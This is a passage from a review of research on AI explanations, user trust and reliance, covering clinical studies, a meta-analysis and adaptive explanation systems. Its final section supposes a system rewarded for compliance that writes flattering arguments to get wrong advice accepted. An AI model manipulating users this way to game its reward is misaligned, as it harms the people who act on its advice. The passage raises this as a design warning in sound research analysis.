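An explanation can also save people effort by giving them a reason to stop researching. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI was wrong about half of the eight claims. It always displayed its certainty, and participants could open the two documents behind each verdict. Some also got a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty.

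People used 73% of the AI's correct verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones, and the explanations made no significant difference to either figure. But the explanations did lead people to read less. Among participants without a written explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. The explanations may have let people reach equally good decisions with less reading, or people may have replaced the documents with the AI's own summary of them, which always supported its verdict. The data fit both interpretations, but the difference would matter if a system's summaries were less faithful. People who trusted the system more also reported using its explanations more and the documents less, although these correlations were modest (0.26 and −0.29).

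### Clinicians, and whether they know what helps them

In the Oxford study *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians, nearly all of them sonographers, to estimate the age of a foetus from an ultrasound image of its head, without taking the usual measurements. The clinicians judged 65 images, first without help, then with a model's estimates, and finally with explanations as well. The explanations matched regions of the image to similar regions in images the model had learned from.

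The clinicians' average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone, 15.7 days with the model's estimates and 14.3 days with explanations as well. Only the first improvement was statistically significant. Explanations slightly raised the clinicians' confidence, but had no significant effect on their trust in the model or on how far they moved towards its estimates. If anything, the clinicians agreed more with the statement "I distrust the algorithm" after seeing explanations.

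Six of the ten became more accurate with explanations and four became less accurate, with changes ranging from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. The plausible range for the average effect, calculated from these individual changes, is from about 4.4 days better to 1.7 days worse, so the study can't rule out a useful benefit. It also can't separate the effect of explanations from that of practice, since everyone saw the explanations last.

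A smaller error also doesn't show that a clinician used the explanations to check the model. The model's error was only 9.4 days, so most people could improve just by deferring to it. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% when the explanations appeared, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another, who said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", went from 97% agreement to 69%, and their error grew by 4.4 days.

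Clinicians who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to improve more. Rated helpfulness correlated with the change in error at −0.74, although with ten people the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.9.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) reported a less encouraging result about self-report in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. They had 86 intensive-care doctors choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Depending on the case, the doctors saw no advice, the doses other doctors had prescribed, an AI's recommended doses, or the AI's doses with the factors that most influenced the recommendation.

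The AI's advice shifted doctors' fluid doses by 90 millilitres an hour without an explanation and 85 with one, compared with the doses chosen by doctors who saw no advice. For the blood-pressure drug, the two shifts were the same to the nearest hundredth of a unit. The doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5, and these ratings did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations.

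That conclusion is reasonable, but the missing correlation is weaker evidence for it than it seems. The explanations hardly changed the doctors' doses, so there was little influence for the ratings to track. Closeness to the AI's dose is also an odd measure of an explanation's usefulness. A doctor who ignored the AI's dose because the explanation showed it relied on an irrelevant blood test would rate the explanation as useful but score low on following the advice. Some doctors did complain that the factors shown made no physiological sense.

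The Oxford study compared ratings with changes in accuracy, which is closer to what people mean by "helpful". The sepsis researchers couldn't do this because nobody has established the right dose for such patients. Both results can be true, since people may have some idea whether an explanation improved their work even if their opinion of it barely predicts how closely they follow the system's advice.

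Doctors vary greatly in how well they resist bad advice. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% rejected an AI's wrong advice about a skin problem. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical-care physicians imperfect advice on six complex cases. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice. Those who saw less prescriptive advice, meant to leave more room for their own reasoning, chose it only 42.9% of the time. Specialists working in their own field may need less help to spot an error than the people in most experiments.

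### Choosing an explanation by how people rate it

A study at Georgia Tech suggests that designers should not choose between kinds of explanation just by asking users which they prefer. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Silva, Schrum and colleagues gave 286 people multiple-choice questions about short stories, such as what a character would probably do next. A virtual agent suggested an answer to each question. One group got no explanations, and the other seven groups each got a different type. These included the probability of each answer, a decision tree, similar past cases, and counterfactuals, which describe what would have to change for the agent to give another answer.

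People rated the explanations on a 30-item questionnaire scored out of 210. Counterfactuals scored highest, at 177, significantly above the 158 for no explanation. Probabilities scored lowest, at 145. The more explainable people found the agent, the more they said they trusted it, with a correlation of 0.56. However, the type of explanation had no significant effect on trust, on how much right or wrong advice people accepted, or on their accuracy. Rated explainability correlated with accuracy at only 0.15, accounting for about 2% of the variation in accuracy.

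People had clear preferences, but these made no detectable difference to their decisions. A designer who followed the ratings would drop probabilities first, even though showing a confidence figure had greatly improved decisions with the faulty robot. The way people habitually answer questionnaires may explain part of the correlation between explainability and trust, as it may with the robot ratings.

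But the experiment was not a good test of whether explanations can expose errors. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, and when the agent was wrong, its explanation consistently supported the wrong answer, so even a careful reader might not have noticed a problem. Each group also had only about 36 people, so a moderate difference between two types of explanation could have gone undetected.

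### A small average benefit

The largest recent summary of this research is Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, which pooled the results of 27 articles on tasks in which people choose between set options. People given an AI's advice and an explanation did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people given the advice alone by only 0.09 (95% range 0.01 to 0.16).

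If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.09 means that a random person with explanations would outperform a random person without them about 52.5% of the time. The real benefit may be smaller still. Haag graded the studies by their risk of bias, for instance from poorly documented random assignment or selective reporting:

| Risk of bias | Benefit of explanations over advice alone |
|---|---|
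| Low | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

The average effect was 0.11 for explanations that showed which features mattered, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

The meta-analysis pools overall performance, so it can't show whether people caught more errors or just accepted more advice from systems that were usually right. An average near zero could also result from a gain when the advice was right and an equal loss when it was wrong.

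Supporters of explanations can fairly object that such an average mixes explanations people could check with many they couldn't. People were better at rejecting wrong answers when the explanation showed a path going through a wall, showed a microphone reading that contradicted a camera, or gave an argument they could check against a passage. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations of chest X-rays made non-specialists more accurate. Explanations also have uses that an accuracy score doesn't measure, such as helping developers find faults in a model.

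One argument against explanations is that the system that makes the mistake usually supplies the explanation too. If it has misread the evidence, its explanation will probably repeat the error in fluent prose. Explanations can then take up people's time or raise their confidence without improving their decisions. They may also harm some users whom nobody can identify in advance. In the Oxford study, age, experience and earlier opinions about AI did not predict which clinicians would do worse. Nicolson and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act requires human overseers to be able to interpret a high-risk system's output correctly, and that explanations may not help all of them do so.

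The critics have the better argument against adding explanations by default, but their evidence doesn't count against explanations that make errors easy to see. There is also no obviously better substitute. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, changed when people saw advice from a system that was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, the advice appeared only if it contradicted the person's own first answer. People followed it less, which protected them from some errors but also made them reject more correct advice, and their overall accuracy did not change significantly. Adding the system's rating of how similar the two faces were helped no more than showing its verdict alone.

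A designer can test an explanation by giving people advice known to be wrong, with or without the explanation, and comparing how often they accept it. If each person saw one wrong recommendation, a study would need about 95 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 60% to 40%. The test also needs correct advice, because an explanation that made people reject all advice would otherwise pass.

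## Systems that estimate trust during use and adapt their explanations

An explanation that helps one person may slow down or mislead another, so some researchers want systems to choose explanations for each user. Gurney and colleagues tested first choice as a predictor for this purpose, since a robot could then explain itself more fully to people who ignore its early advice. Such a system would need to estimate trust during use and have a rule for how much to explain at each level of trust.

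### Updating an estimate after each success or failure

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat trust as a number between 0 and 1 that changes each time a robot succeeds or fails. They represent it with a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each value between 0 and 1 is. Two positive numbers, α and β, determine its shape, and its mean is the prediction:

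predicted trust = α ÷ (α + β)

After a success, the model adds a fixed amount *s* to α. After a failure, it adds a different fixed amount *f* to β. Suppose Oskar starts with α = 6 and β = 4, and for him *s* is 2 and *f* is 4:

| Event | α | β | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Robot succeeds | 8 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Robot fails | 8 | 8 | 0.50 |
| Robot succeeds | 10 | 8 | 0.56 |

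The failure lowers Oskar's predicted trust by more than either success raises it. The changes also shrink with experience, because each success or failure adds a fixed amount to a growing total. When α is 60 and β is 30, a failure lowers his trust only from 0.67 to 0.64. If the robot keeps succeeding 80% of the time, his trust will settle at (0.8 × 2) ÷ (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4) = 0.67. Someone who gave successes and failures equal weight would settle at 0.80, the robot's true success rate.

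Guo and Yang fit four numbers for each person: the starting α, the starting β, *s* and *f*. They choose the values that best explain the trust ratings the person has given so far, and use earlier users' values as a guide when there are few ratings.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who had steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' images for threats. The drones' automatic threat detector was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model received a person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that, and predicted the others with a typical error of 0.072. Guo and Yang also cut down two older models to use the same information, and these had errors of 0.101 and 0.139. The new model's error fell to 0.059 when it received a rating every second trial, and rose to 0.085 when it received one every 25th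 trial.

Guo and Yang don't report how well they could have predicted trust by just repeating each person's latest rating. That might have worked nearly as well as their model, because most people's trust settled down after the early trials. The model also fit poorly for participants whose ratings swung widely throughout and for four who nearly always reported very low trust.

Other research supports the model's main assumptions. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*, the AI's wrong verdicts changed trust ratings by 15.8 points on average and its correct ones by 3.0, and both changes shrank with repetition. But a model that uses only past successes and failures can't predict that people will rate wrong advice lower before they get any feedback, as the clinicians in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*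 did.

Guo and Yang's model combines self-report with a log of what the drones did. It doesn't use data on whether Oskar followed their alerts, so it predicts how much trust he would report. To forecast his compliance, a designer still has to find out how closely it matches his reported trust.

### Models of people's decisions

In *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025), participants recruited online tried to detect deepfakes, which are realistic fakes made with AI. Some saw an AI's advice while they decided, and others saw it after an initial evaluation. The advice improved their detection, and its timing made no difference to performance. Based on their model, the researchers suggested that people's willingness to agree with the AI changed during the task along with their trust, which depended on how capable they expected the AI to be.

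Expectations also matter in Guo and Yang's model, where a failure lowers trust more when trust is high. The failure in the table lowered Oskar's trust by 0.17. If his trust had been 0.33 at that point (α = 4, β = 8), it would have fallen by only 0.08. The deepfake model goes further by relating trust to what people do next, which an adaptive system needs to predict.

A single trust score can still miss what someone has learned. *Learning to Trust* (2026) models people's judgements with two numbers, their baseline trust in an AI and their sensitivity to its stated confidence. After each trial, both change in proportion to how far the outcome differed from what the person expected. This model would suit someone like Milan, who had learned how to read the faulty reconnaissance robot's confidence figure rather than simply coming to trust the robot more or less.

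Average behaviour can hide similar differences. Love and colleagues note that people in advice experiments typically move about 30% of the way towards an adviser's estimate. One person might do this every time, while another ignores seven recommendations out of ten and fully adopts the other three. The second person may already be choosing carefully, so a longer explanation of every recommendation could waste their time.

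### Explaining more when trust seems low

In *Personalized Agent Explanations for Human-Agent Teamwork* (Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues, 2023), 60 people worked with a robot called RescueBot to rescue simulated disaster victims. One version of the robot estimated trust from the suggestions people followed and rejected, and gave more reasons when its estimate fell. Another gave more reasons when people were performing badly, and a third when their workload was low. The comparison version varied its explanations at random.

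The version that adapted to trust received higher trust ratings than the random version, but people who used it did not score significantly better. People who used the version that adapted to performance scored lower than those who used the random version (19.2 points on average, compared with 25.0), although they found the explanations more satisfying (4.2 compared with 3.7). Verhagen and colleagues think struggling participants lost time because they had the most to read. None of these results is secure, because only about 15 people used each version.

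The higher trust ratings look particularly uncertain given an earlier bachelor's thesis by one of the co-authors. *Tailoring User-Aware Agent Explanations to Properly Align Human Trust* (Vogel, 2022) compared 11 people who used the trust-adapting version with 15 who used the random one, and found no significant difference in trust, score or suggestions ignored. The later paper probably includes these participants, because the task was the same and Vogel had wanted four more people to bring the smaller group up to 15. If so, the difference in trust became significant only after a few people joined.

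In Vogel's experiment, the robot's estimates of trust correlated at only 0.19 with people's answers to a trust questionnaire, though with 26 participants the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.21 to 0.54. Another problem is that each rejected suggestion lowered the estimate, even if the person was right to reject it. In the reconnaissance experiment, however, people who made more correct decisions tended to report more trust. Vogel's method would have lowered its estimate of their trust whenever they correctly rejected a suggestion, and the robot would have given them more reasons to comply.

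In *The Influence of Adapting an Agent's Explanation Style*, a Delft master's thesis with 46 participants, Kap (2022) adapted explanations to a role instead of to estimated trust. Kap first asked people to rank explanation styles for several situations in a rescue mission. In the main experiment, everyone played the team leader. One group got explanations in styles chosen from the rankings, and the other got random styles. The first group reported more trust, understanding and satisfaction, but did not perform significantly better or show significantly better awareness of the situation. It is not surprising that people liked explanations that others had ranked highly.

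### Arguing against the AI when trust is high

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) got better results by also giving people reasons to doubt the AI. University graduates answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10.

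These ratings were related to what people did on the next problem. When the AI contradicted them, doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Srinivasan and Thomason report correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between trust and the switch fraction, but they calculated these from the average at each trust level. Averaging removes most of the differences between people, so these figures aren't comparable with the 0.43 from the robot experiment.

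The adaptive system added an argument for the AI's answer when someone's trust was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when it was above 8. Both kinds of explanation improved people's accuracy at those moments by 8% to 20%. Showing the same explanations all the time helped less, and always showing supporting arguments made the doctors less accurate.

Most of these tests used a simulated AI, but the approach also worked with Llama 3.1, a small language model from 2024, on the science questions. There were 30 people in each group:

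| | Not adapted | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct final decisions when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

This is the best evidence so far that adaptation can improve decisions, but the comparison is imperfect because the explanations could change people's later trust, and so change who counted as having low or high trust. For example, if supporting arguments raised trust in everyone except the most stubborn, the remaining low-trust group would look harder to help than the original group. Time to think may also explain some of the benefit, since a ten-second pause after the advice reduced overreliance when trust was high, even without an explanation.

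Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may do little harm if the AI is much more accurate than the user. A rule based on the gap between the user's trust and the AI's accuracy would make more sense than a fixed trust threshold of 8.

The system also depended on people rating their trust after every problem, which few would tolerate at work. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating the ratings from the interaction alone. The best estimates correlated at 0.51 with the ratings of people whose data had not been used to develop the methods. No method scored above 0.50 on F1 for detecting low or high trust. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. For example, a method would score 0.50 if it found half of the low-trust moments and half of its alarms were false.

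People's choices may still be useful for estimating trust. Four of the five methods used information such as the AI's recent accuracy and ignored whether the person had followed its advice, so early compliance has not yet been properly tested as a way to estimate trust.

### What to reward

A system that adapts its explanations needs a measure of success. Compliance is tempting because the system can record it without knowing the right answer, but rewarding compliance also rewards getting people to accept wrong advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who trusted the system more were more likely to accept its corrections when it was right, but also more likely to abandon their own right answers when it was wrong. Both relationships were weak. The published test statistics imply that trust accounted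 for about 6% and 4% of the variation. (The paper gives 24% and 21%, apparently because it reports the correlations without squaring them.)

Suppose a system can either show a confidence figure or write a flattering argument for its recommendation. With the figure, people follow 90% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice. With the argument, they follow 98% and 90%. These are the results for 1,000 recommendations:

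| | Confidence figure | Flattering argument |
|---|---|---|
| **800 right, 200 wrong** | | |
| Recommendations followed | 780 | 964 |
| Correct decisions | 860 | 804 |
| **950 right, 50 wrong** | | |
| Recommendations followed | 870 | 976 |
| Correct decisions | 890 | 936 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 15 | 45 |

A system rewarded for compliance would choose flattery in both cases. This is a realistic worry because Jones and colleagues found that, of the strategies they examined, flattery was most associated with advisers' success in persuading people. Compliance rates wouldn't reveal the damage, since their participants followed bad advice about as often as good advice when they got no feedback.

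Rewarding correct decisions solves the problem in the first case but not in the second. When the AI is right 95% of the time, people make more correct decisions if they accept nearly everything, even though they follow three times as many wrong recommendations. That may be acceptable for film suggestions. But if following a wrong recommendation does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the confidence figure is much better than flattery, with a total harm of 95 + 10 × 15 = 245 compared with 19 + 10 × 45 = 469.

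The system should therefore be scored on the consequences of people's final decisions, with separate scores for right and wrong advice so that a gain in one can't hide a loss in the other. Srinivasan and Thomason similarly propose a reward that weights the two kinds of error, rejecting right advice and following wrong advice, by their importance, though they weighted them equally in their experiments. They also recommend telling people that the system is modelling their trust.

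Calculating these scores requires correct answers, which are often unavailable when a working system gives advice. Designers can use cases whose outcomes become known later, or run tests with advice they know to be wrong. They would have to repeat the tests as the system adapts, because an explanation that helped people catch errors last month may since have changed into one that persuades them to follow the advice.
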